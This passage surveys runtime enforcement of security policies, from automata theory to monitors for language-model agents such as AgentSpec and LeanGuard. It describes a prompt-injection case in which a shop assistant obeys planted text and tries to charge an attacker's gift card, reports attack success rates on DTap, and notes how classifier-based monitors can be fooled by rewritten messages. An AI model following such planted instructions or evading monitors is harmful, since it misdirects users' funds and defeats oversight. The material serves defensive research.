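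Even a well-chosen relation may leave several acceptable outputs. When the mail program tries to send a message without the required warning, the monitor can drop the message or insert the warning, and an owner may have good reasons for either. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, observed that the literature gave no guidance on choosing the best replacement. They split the monitor into three modules. The first generates possible changes to the run, the second removes those that violate the policy, and the third ranks the rest by a criterion the designer supplies. The designer can then change the criterion, for example to favor an extra warning over a lost message, without rewriting the policy.

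## Actions a monitor can see but cannot prevent

The results so far assume that a monitor can stop any action the target proposes. This assumption fails for a rule Schneider considered, which limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. An automaton for that rule receives each advance of the clock as an additional input symbol, and halting the target does not stop the clock.

If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted target takes no more steps. Both versions are safety properties. They differ only in whether the monitor can prevent the action that completes a violation, which is not part of the definition of safety.

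### Controllable and only-observable actions

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the target, and *only-observable* ones, which it can observe but not prevent. A clock tick is only-observable, and for most monitors so is an administrator's decision to give a user a new role. The monitor can still use what it observes, for example by refusing requests that the user's current role does not permit.

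They also specified which executions are possible, using a *trace universe* *U*, a non-empty set of executions that contains every prefix of its members. For rules about time, they took *U* to be all infinite executions with infinitely many ticks, together with their finite prefixes. This assumes that time never stops. Schneider's setting is the special case in which every sequence is possible and every action is controllable.

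In the general setting, *P* is a safety property relative to *U* and the only-observable actions when

> For every σ ∈ *U* with σ ∉ *P*, some finite prefix *w* of σ does not end in an only-observable action and satisfies *w*τ ∉ *P* ∩ *U* for every τ.

The ordinary definition of safety requires only that every violating trace has a prefix that no continuation can repair. Here, the monitor must also have been able to refuse the last action of that prefix. Only continuations in the universe of possible traces count as repairs.

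Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor that can only halt enforces *P* exactly if and only if three conditions hold:

1. *P* is a safety property in this generalised sense.
2. A computer can decide whether any given finite execution has a valid continuation in *U*.
3. The empty execution satisfies *P*.

The theorem also assumes that a computer can decide whether a finite execution belongs to *U*. These three conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's condition was only necessary. The third condition excludes the property that no execution satisfies.

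The conditions are necessary. Suppose a monitor exists, and let σ be an invalid execution in *U*. The monitor must refuse some action of σ, and it can refuse only a controllable one. Let *w* be the prefix that ends with that action. Halting the target there also rules out every continuation of *w*. The monitor never rules out a valid execution, so none of those continuations is valid, which gives the first condition. The second condition holds because a finite execution in *U* has a valid continuation exactly when the monitor allows all its actions. The third holds because the target starts with the empty execution.

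For the converse, let the monitor allow an action exactly when the execution including that action still has a valid continuation in *U*. An execution that passes every such test has no prefix beyond repair, so it is valid by the first condition. We must also show that an only-observable action *o*, which the monitor cannot prevent, never fails the test. Suppose *w* has a valid continuation but *wo* has none. Then *wo* is invalid, so by the first condition it has a prefix that is beyond repair and does not end in an only-observable action. That prefix cannot be *wo* itself, because *wo* ends in *o*, so it is a prefix of *w*. This contradicts the assumption that *w* has a valid continuation.

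### A lockout and a deadline

Two rules show how only-observable actions affect what a monitor can enforce. Both concern a system with the actions *tick*, *fail*, *login*, *request* and *deliver*, of which *tick* and *fail* are only-observable. Basin and colleagues made *fail* only-observable because a monitor that could prevent failures would not need a rule about what follows them.

The first rule is that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure. A login is a violation if three or fewer ticks separate it from an earlier failure. (The fourth tick is needed because the first may come immediately after the failure.) The monitor resets a tick counter at each failure and refuses any login until the counter reaches four. Every violation occurs at a login, which the monitor can prevent, so the rule meets the generalised definition. Basin and colleagues noted that the system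 could ask for permission before each controllable action and try something else if the monitor refuses, which would be less drastic than halting the whole system because someone tried to log in too early.

The second rule is that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. In the same notation, a violation is a request followed by more than three ticks with no delivery in between.

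| Execution | Valid? | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| request | Yes | Must allow it, since a delivery may follow |
| request, tick, tick, tick | Yes | Nothing, and a delivery could still come in time |
| request, tick, tick, tick, tick | No | Nothing, because it cannot prevent a tick |

When an execution violates the deadline rule, the first prefix with no valid continuation ends in a tick, which a monitor can observe but not prevent. The rule is therefore a safety property in the ordinary sense but not in the generalised one, and no halting monitor can enforce it. A monitor could refuse every request, since requests are controllable, but this would enforce a much stricter rule that forbids all requests.

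The same condition appears in later work on AI systems. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) analyses safeguards that can suppress only events the system controls and use only information they observe. Its enforcement theorem requires that a violation first appear at a controlled event, so that the safeguard has a chance to stop it.

### Deciding whether a monitor exists

Policy writers want to know in advance whether a monitor can enforce a policy. This is easy to check for the delivery rule. A deterministic finite automaton describes the rule by counting ticks since the request, and it has no transition for a fourth tick. If an only-observable action, such as this tick, can take the automaton from a live state to rejection, no monitor can enforce the policy. The check is harder for other policies, and Basin and colleagues determined its complexity for four ways of specifying them.

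| How the policy is written | Deciding whether a halting monitor can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton, possibly nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic with time bounds | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | Undecidable |

Linear temporal logic describes sequences with operators such as "always", "until" and "since". A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the policy, and it is as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. For an EXPSPACE-complete problem, the memory may grow exponentially. Time bounds cause this increase from polynomial to exponential because even large bounds are short to write. A bound of a million ticks takes only twenty binary digits, but the translation into ordinary temporal logic spells out each tick.

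If a policy in one of the first three forms is enforceable, the same constructions also produce its monitor. This monitor runs like a security automaton, except that it also discards any state with no valid continuation.

A *pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with a stack. A rule such as "after a failure, undo everything in reverse order before continuing" requires the stack, because a finite automaton cannot store an unlimited number of steps to undo. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing and break the rule.

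No algorithm can settle the question for every pushdown automaton, even when all actions are controllable. For any pushdown automaton, we can define a policy that permits the finite sequences it accepts, the empty sequence and all infinite sequences. Every finite sequence then has a permitted continuation, so the policy is a safety property only if it permits every sequence. This requires the automaton to accept every non-empty finite sequence, and whether a pushdown automaton does so is known to be undecidable.

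### Monitors that delay

Halting is a poor response to an action that is merely too early. Srinivas Pinisetty and colleagues developed monitors that delay actions until a permitted time. They wrote the rules as *timed automata*, which are finite automata with clocks that transitions can test and reset. These monitors output the target's actions in their original order, each at its original time or later.

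Suppose a rule forbids the actions *a* and *b* during the first two time units. If the target proposes *a* at time 1, the monitor holds it until time 2. This works only if the monitor controls both actions. If *a* is uncontrollable and occurs at time 1, it violates the rule, and the monitor cannot correct the violation by delaying any action.

Delaying actions works better for enforcing "not before" rules than "no later than" rules. A monitor could formally satisfy the delivery deadline by holding each request until the delivery arrives and then releasing both together, but a supplier who hasn't received the request has no reason to deliver.

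### When transparency has to give way

*Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* (Renard, Falcone and colleagues, 2019) studies monitors that can delay some actions but must pass on uncontrollable ones as soon as they occur. One of its motivating examples is an aircraft's spoilers, the panels that reduce lift. A monitor placed at the spoilers can block an incoherent movement, but it can only observe the pilot's commands. The paper also treats a read as effectively uncontrollable if the target needs the result before it can write.

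In their main example, a user may write to a shared storage device only after the device has authorised it and while nobody else has locked it. The monitor controls *Write* but not *Auth*, *LockOn* or *LockOff*. If the input is

> Auth, LockOn, Write, LockOff

the monitor has to hold the write until the lock comes off, and it has to pass on LockOff immediately. The output is

> Auth, LockOn, LockOff, Write

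which is valid but has its last two actions in a different order. Renard and colleagues took transparency to mean that the output is the longest valid prefix of the input, and this output isn't a prefix of the input at all. They replaced transparency with *compliance*, which requires that

- the controllable actions in the output are a prefix of those in the input, in the same order
- the uncontrollable actions in the output are exactly those in the input
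- the monitor passes on each uncontrollable action as soon as it occurs, possibly followed by controllable actions it had been holding.

For some properties, a monitor can be sound and compliant even if it holds every controllable action forever. Renard and colleagues therefore added *optimality*, which requires a monitor to release as much as it safely can at each step, whatever uncontrollable actions follow. If another compliant monitor with the same output so far would release more than the optimal one, then some sequence of uncontrollable actions would make that other monitor's output invalid.

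Even so, an optimal monitor may withhold actions from a valid execution. One example is the rule that no failure may occur after a login, where only logins are controllable. A login on its own is valid, but a failure might follow, so the monitor has to hold every login forever. The definitions of Basin and colleagues rule out such a monitor because it interferes with a valid execution, but those of Renard and colleagues count it as optimal. "Enforceable" is therefore a weaker claim in the second framework, and it helps to check which actions the monitor would ever release.

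The soundness guarantee also covers only executions in which Auth comes before any lock event. If the storage device reports LockOn before it has sent Auth, it violates the rule in the example. The monitor could not have prevented this violation, and no later action can repair it. The monitor holds any writes that the user attempts before Auth.

The monitor's builder determines what the monitor may release by working out in advance the states from which releasing held actions can always restore validity, whatever uncontrollable actions occur. These states depend on which actions the monitor is holding, since an extra action in the buffer gives it an extra option.

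When a rule includes timing constraints, the monitor may also have to revise its plans. For example, a rule might require a write to come at least two time units after the last LockOff. Renard and colleagues traced the following run under this rule.

| Time | Input | Output | Writes on hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auth | Auth | None |
| 2 | LockOn | LockOn | None |
| 4 | Write | nothing | One |
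| 5 | LockOff | LockOff | One, planned for time 7 |
| 6 | LockOn | LockOn | One, with no planned time |
| 7 | Write | nothing | Two, with no planned time |
| 8 | LockOff | LockOff | Two, planned for time 10 |
| 10 | | Write, Write | None |

At time 5 the monitor schedules the first write, but one time unit later someone locks the device again, so the write can't go ahead as planned. If others kept locking the device within two time units of each release, the user's writes would never go through. Renard and colleagues also relaxed soundness for timed rules, so that the output may be invalid for a while as long as it eventually becomes and stays valid.

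### Actions the monitor can cause

A monitor cannot enforce the delivery deadline by halting or delaying actions, but it could if it were able to make the delivery itself. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) therefore splits the controllable actions further into *suppressible* actions, which the monitor can prevent, and *causable* actions, which it can perform. All other actions are only-observable.

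The running example is a set of numbered doors. The monitor can keep a door shut, so opening is suppressible, and it can shut an open door, so closing is causable. It cannot hold a door open. Knocking is only-observable because a sensor reports it to the monitor, but the monitor can neither cause nor prevent it. The monitor therefore cannot enforce the safety property "nobody ever knocks".

Now suppose that a door may not open within five time units of closing, and that an open door must close within five time units of opening. Door 1 opens at time 0, door 2 closes at time 1, and at time 5 the target tries to open door 2. The monitor suppresses that action because door 2 closed only four time units earlier, and it closes door 1 because that door has been open for five time units.

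One correction can require another. If a rule requires door 2 to close whenever door 1 stays shut, a monitor that suppresses the opening of door 1 must also close door 2. The monitor repeats its check until no violation remains. Hublet and colleagues assumed that no action is both suppressible and causable, because otherwise the monitor might add and remove the same action forever.

The policies that Hublet and colleagues studied can also refer to data, which finite automata and ordinary temporal logic cannot do when the number of possible values is unlimited. For example, a privacy rule might require that every use of a piece of personal data follow the owner's consent to that particular use. Allowing such policies makes it undecidable in general whether a policy is enforceable, even if it refers only to the past and present. But Hublet and colleagues found a restricted form in which every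 policy is enforceable. In this form, each way of violating the policy must involve a suppressible action that the target is attempting, or the absence of a causable action, so the monitor always has something to remove or add. They proved that every enforceable policy of the kind they studied is equivalent to one in this form, although no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given policy has such an equivalent.

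They built a tool called EnfPoly and compared it with GREP, an earlier tool by Renard and two colleagues, on three timed policies without data. EnfPoly took 40 to 90 percent less processing time on two of them. On the third, GREP was up to 20 percent faster when events were frequent. On randomly generated policies with data, EnfPoly averaged less than 0.1 milliseconds per event.

### Acting before the deadline

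EnfPoly is a *reactive* monitor, which acts only when the target does something. It closed door 1 on time because the target happened to try another door at time 5. If the target had done nothing until time 9, door 1 would have stayed open until then. A *proactive* monitor can also act when the target is silent. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) developed such a monitor for policies that refer to data, and *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) extended it and made it faster in a tool called EnfGuard.

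In an example from the 2025 paper, whenever *A* occurs with some value, *B* must occur with the same value within thirty time units. *A* is only-observable and *B* is causable. When *A*(1) occurs at time 0, the monitor records an obligation to see *B*(1) and reduces the time remaining at each tick. The target does nothing more until time 50, so the monitor performs *B*(1) itself at time 30. Waiting until then gives the target the full thirty units to meet the obligation on its own.

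The delivery deadline becomes enforceable in the same way if *deliver* is causable. This is consistent with the theorem of Basin and colleagues, which concerns monitors that can only halt the system. In practice, the monitor must be able to perform the required action itself. A monitor with access to a database can delete a customer's records when the legal deadline arrives, but it cannot deliver a parcel that nobody has packed. The model treats every action as instantaneous, so if the deletion takes an hour, the designer has to set the deadline an hour earlier.

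A proactive monitor needs a last moment at which to act, but a rule that something must happen "eventually" sets no deadline. *Prompt Runtime Enforcement* (2025) points out that a monitor may put off satisfying such a rule indefinitely, and proposes replacing open-ended eventualities with *prompt* ones.

Speed matters more for these monitors than for those that only halt, because a monitor that is still computing when the deadline passes has failed to enforce the rule. Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 policies by replaying real and synthetic logs at increasing speeds. The real logs came from a job application system, a Nokia data collection campaign and the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform. A policy counted as enforced in real time if the longest delay was shorter than the interval between two timestamps.

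EnfGuard could express all 39 policies, while the 2024 tool could express 17 and EnfPoly 7. EnfGuard kept up with 1,000 to 14,000 events per second on simpler policies that required few interventions, and with roughly 20 to 200 when it often had to compute statistics or cause actions. On the job application system's privacy policies, it was 1.5 to 30 times faster than the 2024 tool. It could not enforce one Internet Computer policy in real time at any speed tested. A tool that only reports violations handled more than 3,700 events per second on the same policy, so the slowness seems to come from EnfGuard's method rather than the policy.

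### Between one tick and the next

A car's distance from the vehicle ahead changes continuously, so a violation can occur between two clock ticks. The monitor cannot forbid the distance to shrink, just as it cannot forbid time to pass, and can influence the distance only through the car's controls. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) observed that earlier timed monitors either only delay actions, which does not suit a controller that must keep responding, or edit actions only at clock ticks. Their monitor uses a *hybrid automaton*, a state machine in which each state also has equations for how physical quantities change over time. The monitor predicts when the car would leave the permitted region and can suppress, delay or insert a command at any instant before then.

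In their example, a cruise control must keep the car more than 10 metres behind another that travels at a steady 50 km/h. The car starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and a faulty controller keeps telling it to accelerate. Without a monitor, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. The automaton permits acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres, and the monitor intervenes four times:

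| Time (s) | Controller's command | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Accelerate | Delays it to 1.29, when the gap is large enough |
| 5.22 | None | Inserts "cruise" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 9.00 | Accelerate | Suppresses it, because the gap is about 79 m |
| 10.67 | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The two insertions fall between ticks, so a monitor that acts only at ticks would have made them too late. The prediction is only as accurate as the equations, though. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the forecast is wrong until the monitor's next observation, and the margin has to be large enough to cover the error.

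### Actions that never reach the monitor

All these classifications assume that the monitor at least learns of every relevant action. In practice, a developer has to connect each concrete operation in the program to an abstract action in the policy. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Optus, an Australian telecommunications company from which an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of the country's population in 2022. Optus had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, the system did not invoke it for an old interface still reachable from the internet.

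In this theory's terms, the policy might have been that only authenticated users may perform the action *APIAccess*. Requests through both the new and old interfaces should have counted as that action, but only those through the new interface did. The policy's author would have classed requests through the old interface as suppressible, but the monitor could not even observe them.

Hublet and colleagues therefore model the connection as a separate component with its own correctness conditions. It translates the program's operations into the policy's actions, and the monitor's decisions back into operations. They built a library that does this for Python programs, with EnfGuard as the monitor, and wrote checklists for auditing the result. A developer still has to decide which operations count as a use of personal data and which user click counts as consent.

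## Monitors that must answer each request before seeing the next

Most operations that a developer connects to a policy are calls that return a value, and the program waits for that value before it continues. In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010), Ligatti and Reddy pointed out that earlier models could not describe monitors that change these values, because the models included actions but not their results.

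Ligatti and Reddy illustrated the problem with a program that reads some input and then outputs it:

> x = input(); output(x)

A monitor cannot buffer "input" here, because the program has nothing to output until it receives a value. If the monitor makes up a value for x, the program outputs that value, and its actions are no longer the ones it would have proposed without the monitor. The edit-automaton model therefore does not cover programs like this one.

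### Mandatory results automata

Ligatti and Reddy's alternative is the *mandatory results automaton*, which stands between the target and the system that carries out its actions. It handles four kinds of event:

- an action arrives from the target
- the automaton sends an action to the system
- a result arrives from the system
- the automaton returns a result to the target.

The automaton has a set of states, an initial state and a transition function δ. δ takes the current state and the event that has just arrived, and returns the next state and one event to output. Whether the arriving event is an action or a result, the output can be either. If the automaton outputs an action, it waits for the system's result. If it outputs a result, the target can make its next request. The automaton can therefore perform any number of actions of its own before it answers the target, but it receives no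 further request until it answers.

In one of their examples, the target asks to shut down the computer. The automaton opens a window asking the user to confirm, instead of passing the request on. If the result is "OK", the automaton sends the shutdown to the system. If the result is "cancel", it returns an empty result to the target, and the computer stays on.

The model assumes that the target waits for a result after every action, though many real programs don't need to. Ligatti and Reddy suggested that a model between this one and edit automata might be more accurate. Its monitor would have to determine when the target is waiting and for which result, perhaps by analyzing the target's code, and they expected that to get complicated.

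### Filtering a result and an action

Suppose the owner of a computer wants a program to work with ordinary files but learn nothing about hidden ones. Ligatti and Reddy's automaton for a similar policy removes hidden files from directory listings. That isn't enough here, because the program could guess a hidden file's name and try to read it. We can add a rule for reads and get an automaton with two states, *idle* and *listing*:

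| State | Event that arrives | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *idle* | list | list, to the system | *listing* |
| *listing* | a list of files | the list without hidden files, to the target | *idle* |
| *idle* | read a hidden file | "no such file", to the target | *idle* |
| *idle* | anything else | the same event, passed on | *idle* |

Now let the directory contain foo.txt and .hidden, and let the program list it and try to read both files.

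| Target requests | System receives | System returns | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | list | foo.txt, .hidden | foo.txt |
| read .hidden | nothing | nothing | "no such file" |
| read foo.txt | read foo.txt | the contents | the contents |

The automaton changes the listing returned for the first request and blocks the second request. A suppression automaton could also block the second, but it could not return a result to the target. None of the four earlier kinds of automaton can change the listing as this one does. For the first request, the system receives exactly the action that the target requested, so a record of actions alone would show no intervention.

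### What these automata can enforce

We call a sequence of the four kinds of event an *exchange*, to distinguish it from an execution, which contains only actions. A policy here defines which exchanges are valid, so it can specify how the monitor must respond as well as what may reach the system. For example, the policy for directory listings requires the monitor to pass on each request for a listing and to return exactly the filtered list. Ligatti and Reddy did not need a separate transparency requirement, because a policy can include it.

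An automaton *soundly enforces* a policy if every exchange it can produce is valid. It *completely enforces* the policy if it can produce every valid exchange, and *precisely enforces* it if it does both. (This is a different meaning of "precise" from the earlier one, which required the monitor to pass on each action of a valid execution immediately.)

Ligatti gave exact conditions for all three. Some automaton soundly enforces a policy if and only if there is a set *R* of valid finite exchanges, which a computer program can list, such that

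1. *R* contains the empty exchange.
2. For every *x* in *R* and every event *e* that could arrive next, either *x* followed by *e* is already valid, or some output *e*′ makes "*x*, *e*, *e*′" a member of *R*.
3. Every invalid infinite exchange has a prefix that ends just before an arriving event and is not in *R*.

(Ligatti's version checks separately that each output is valid. Requiring every member of *R* to be valid ensures that the automaton can find such an output.)

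*R* contains the situations in which the automaton can safely wait for the next event. For every event that could arrive, the automaton must have an output that leads to another situation in *R*, unless it would be valid never to respond. The third condition ensures that if the automaton stays within *R* forever, any infinite exchange it produces is valid.

An automaton can enforce a policy that forbids the system to *receive* a shutdown, but not one that forbids the target to *request* a shutdown, because arriving events are what Basin and colleagues call only-observable.

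The apple market policy is harder to enforce here than it was with edit automata. When the automaton sends "take(3)" to the system, the result may never come back, and the exchange then ends with the apples taken but not paid for. If it sends "pay(3)" first, the customer may end up having paid for nothing. If the policy counts both outcomes as invalid, a sound automaton can never let a purchase begin. Edit automata avoided this problem because their definition of enforcement ignored the state of the output partway through a release.

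If the owner tolerates a half-finished purchase while a result is pending, the automaton can hold actions back. It answers "take(3)" with a made-up "done", and when the customer pays, it sends both actions to the system. This works because the automaton can predict the result of taking apples, but it would not work for reading a file, whose contents the automaton can't predict.

For precise enforcement, the empty exchange must be valid, and every invalid infinite exchange must have an invalid prefix that ends just before an arriving event. Ligatti's remaining condition concerns what happens when an event arrives after a valid exchange. There are two permitted cases:

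- The exchange is valid as it stands, and no output could ever lead to another valid exchange.
- The exchange is invalid, exactly one output makes it valid, and every other output rules out a valid exchange for good.

Precise enforcement requires the policy to dictate every move the monitor makes. An automaton can soundly enforce the mail program's rule about warnings, but none can precisely enforce it, because the rule lets the monitor choose between dropping a message and inserting a warning. Complete enforcement is similarly restrictive, because it requires that after any arriving event, either none of the monitor's possible outputs can lead to a valid exchange, or exactly one can and giving no output is invalid.

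Ligatti and Reddy described these automata as stronger than truncation automata and weaker than edit automata. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) found that monitors that return results can enforce every safety policy and some others, including nontrivial liveness policies. This is consistent with the earlier result that precise enforcement covers only safety properties, because that result concerned violations that only the target might repair. Under the directory-listing policy, an exchange that ends with an unanswered request is invalid, but the monitor itself can repair it.

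### Tool calls as requests

A language-model agent works like these targets. A program gives a language model a task and a list of tools, such as functions that send an email or issue a refund. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, the program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model chooses the next call. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for such agents, describes their runs as this cycle. A monitor cannot buffer a call such as a database search, because the model needs the result before it chooses the next call.

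*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies *gates*, which must allow, block or replace each tool call before it has an irreversible effect. If a gate must also leave every compliant run unchanged at each step, it can enforce only safety properties. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by buffering the payment, but a gate cannot, for the same reason that a halting monitor cannot enforce the file-closing rule. Allowing a gate to replace calls does not let it enforce more properties, just as allowing a monitor to edit did not under the original definition of precise enforcement.

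### How two systems intervene

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has three parts. A *trigger* names an event, a *check* lists conditions, and an *enforcement* specifies what to do if they all hold. In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user to approve the transfer. The conditions are ordinary functions that return true or false and can inspect the user's request and the run so far.

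AgentSpec intercepts the agent before an action, after the action produces a result, and when the agent declares its task finished. It can stop the agent, ask the user, perform a predefined action, or tell the model it has broken a rule and have it propose something else.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. Its rules come in three types. A *permit* authorises a class of calls, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks a call. LeanGuard intercepts every tool call and allows it only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no error occurs during the check, so it refuses a call when data is missing.

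The rules can refer to the past with three operators, which state that something was true at the previous relevant event, happened at least once, or has been true ever since some earlier event. A rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or allow only one change per order. To enforce the one-change limit, LeanGuard records a permitted call before the tool runs. If it waited for the result, the agent could make the same change again before the first call returned.

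Sankar and colleagues illustrated LeanGuard with an AI shop assistant that reads an instruction an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The assistant obeys and tries to charge the price difference for an exchange to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard leaves the planted text in the result but refuses the call, because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The assistant then asks the customer, who confirms on a screen that the assistant does not control, and LeanGuard allows the corrected call. The confirmation covers only that exchange and works only once.

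The next table compares the interventions with the moves of the earlier automata.

| Intervention | Sent to the tool | Returned to the agent | Closest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: stop | nothing | nothing | Halt |
| AgentSpec: ask the user | the call, if the user approves | its result | Accept or halt |
| AgentSpec: predefined action | the predefined action | its result | Insert |
| AgentSpec: self-examination | nothing | notice of the violation | Suppress |
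| LeanGuard: refuse | nothing | a refusal, with or without reasons | Suppress |

AgentSpec can intervene in the same ways as an edit automaton, and LeanGuard in the same ways as a suppression automaton. Both can also answer a request without running it, as a mandatory results automaton can, but neither relies on that model's ability to change the results that tools return.

Sankar and colleagues also built a search that replaces a refused call with a permitted one and proves that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. This would let a monitor replace actions. They tested the search only on recorded refusals. Argument values caused 252 of these, and the search repaired 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds.

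### How they performed

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, the first of which writes and runs Python code. They gave this agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec dataset and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 percent. Wang and colleagues reported over 90 percent, which matches their counts if one leaves out two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. Acting as the user, they inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

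A simulated household robot was given tasks from SafeAgentBench, which pairs dangerous instructions with safe ones. AgentSpec cut the share of dangerous tasks the robot carried out from up to 79 percent in a category to zero in all ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In eight driving scenarios based on traffic violations, the vehicle obeyed the law in every run with AgentSpec. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

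Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on two benchmarks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecommunications company. DTap tests whether attackers can misuse an agent, either through direct instructions or text planted in the data it reads.

| Measure | No monitor | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons |
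|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: runs flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |

On τ²-bench, agents without a monitor made at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids. With LeanGuard, they made none. When refusals included reasons, agents retried blocked calls less often, and four of the five models completed more tasks than with bare refusals. The largest model completed 71.2 percent of tasks with reasons and 75.9 percent without them. Each model attempted each task only once per set-up, so small differences may be due to chance.

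On DTap, LeanGuard's protection substantially reduced success on legitimate tasks. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's records but not to change anything, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones. Success did not fall in the telecommunications tasks, where no legitimate task required a change. The experiment therefore mainly shows the effect of enforcing a much stricter policy than the owner wants, not how well LeanGuard separates attacks from legitimate work when the agent's permissions allow both.

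### What is guaranteed and what rests on judgement

Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This guarantee prevents every forbidden change only if the monitor's information matches the real state of the system and every call that matters passes through the monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states nearly the same two assumptions for its system, FORGE, which checks rules against the recorded history of several agents. Both guarantees hold however badly the model reasons, because they concern only which calls reach the tools.

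They do not show that the policy matches what its owner intended. LeanGuard's 45 rules for τ²-bench cover only the parts of the written instructions that a monitor can enforce on tool calls. This is one reason a judge model still flagged 5.6 percent of the runs in which no forbidden call occurred. That figure is uncertain because the judge, the largest of the five models tested, graded its own runs along with the others and could overlook evidence that LeanGuard had checked.

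Owners may also have a language model write the rules. In the AgentSpec experiments, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule protected only the configuration files that appeared in its examples. Another banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which also stopped it from watering a houseplant. AgentSpec enforces such rules as written, even when they are bad. For LeanGuard, a model drafted the policies and people corrected them before the tests.

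Some rules require the monitor to make a judgement each time it applies them. Ray compares three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. The assistant must not transfer more than a fixed amount to anyone in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A monitor can check the first two exactly by adding up payments and recording the revocation. To check the third, it must decide whether a text contains personal information, and any classifier that does this will make mistakes.

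*Sapien* (2026) makes the division explicit in its policy language. The permitted order of calls, and the relations between their arguments and earlier results, are patterns that the monitor checks exactly. A language model classifies conditions written in ordinary English. If a rule combines the two, it is only as reliable as the classifier, unless the exact part is enough to refuse the call by itself. For example, a monitor can exactly enforce an owner's ban on email to recipients outside the approved list, but the ban also blocks harmless messages.

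Ray showed that a classifier's errors force a trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked calls. For a given kind of decision, each rate of missed violations has a lowest rate of wrongly blocked calls that any combination of rules using the same information can achieve. One can calibrate the classifier on past violations so that it misses no more than a chosen share of similar ones in future, but a poor enough classifier may meet that target only by blocking everything. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker rewrites a message to fool the classifier. Because a blocked agent tries something else, error rates from recorded runs may not predict what happens once the monitor intervenes.

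A monitor needs the right information to apply even an exact rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested formal monitoring on existing security benchmarks, concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the record of a run contains as on what the rule language can express. In AgentSpec's coding agent, for example, each call to the Python interpreter is a single action, however many things the program does. To decide whether the program is dangerous, the rules check its code for patterns, such as a request to a website not on an approved list. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. LeanGuard takes a cautious approach and refuses calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. Such calls made up 13 percent of those it stopped on DTap.

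## Computing power, memory and advance knowledge of the target

Even when a rule is exact, a monitor must compute whether the next action would break it and remember as much of the run as that computation needs. The proof that halting monitors enforce only safety properties puts no limit on computing power or memory, and such limits make fewer policies enforceable. The proof also assumes that the target might do anything. Owners often know that the target cannot behave in certain ways, and this knowledge makes more policies enforceable.

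### Policies a monitor can compute

A rule might let the target start another program only if that program would eventually finish. This rule is a safety property, because once the target starts a program that would run forever, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish (Turing's halting problem), so no monitor can enforce the rule exactly.

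Viswanathan (2000) therefore added the condition, left implicit by Schneider, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether any given finite execution is valid. Viswanathan also proved that the policies that meet this condition as well as Schneider's are exactly the *co-recursively enumerable* ones. A policy is in this class if there is a procedure that takes a program's text, rejects the program after a finite time when it violates the policy, and runs forever when it complies.

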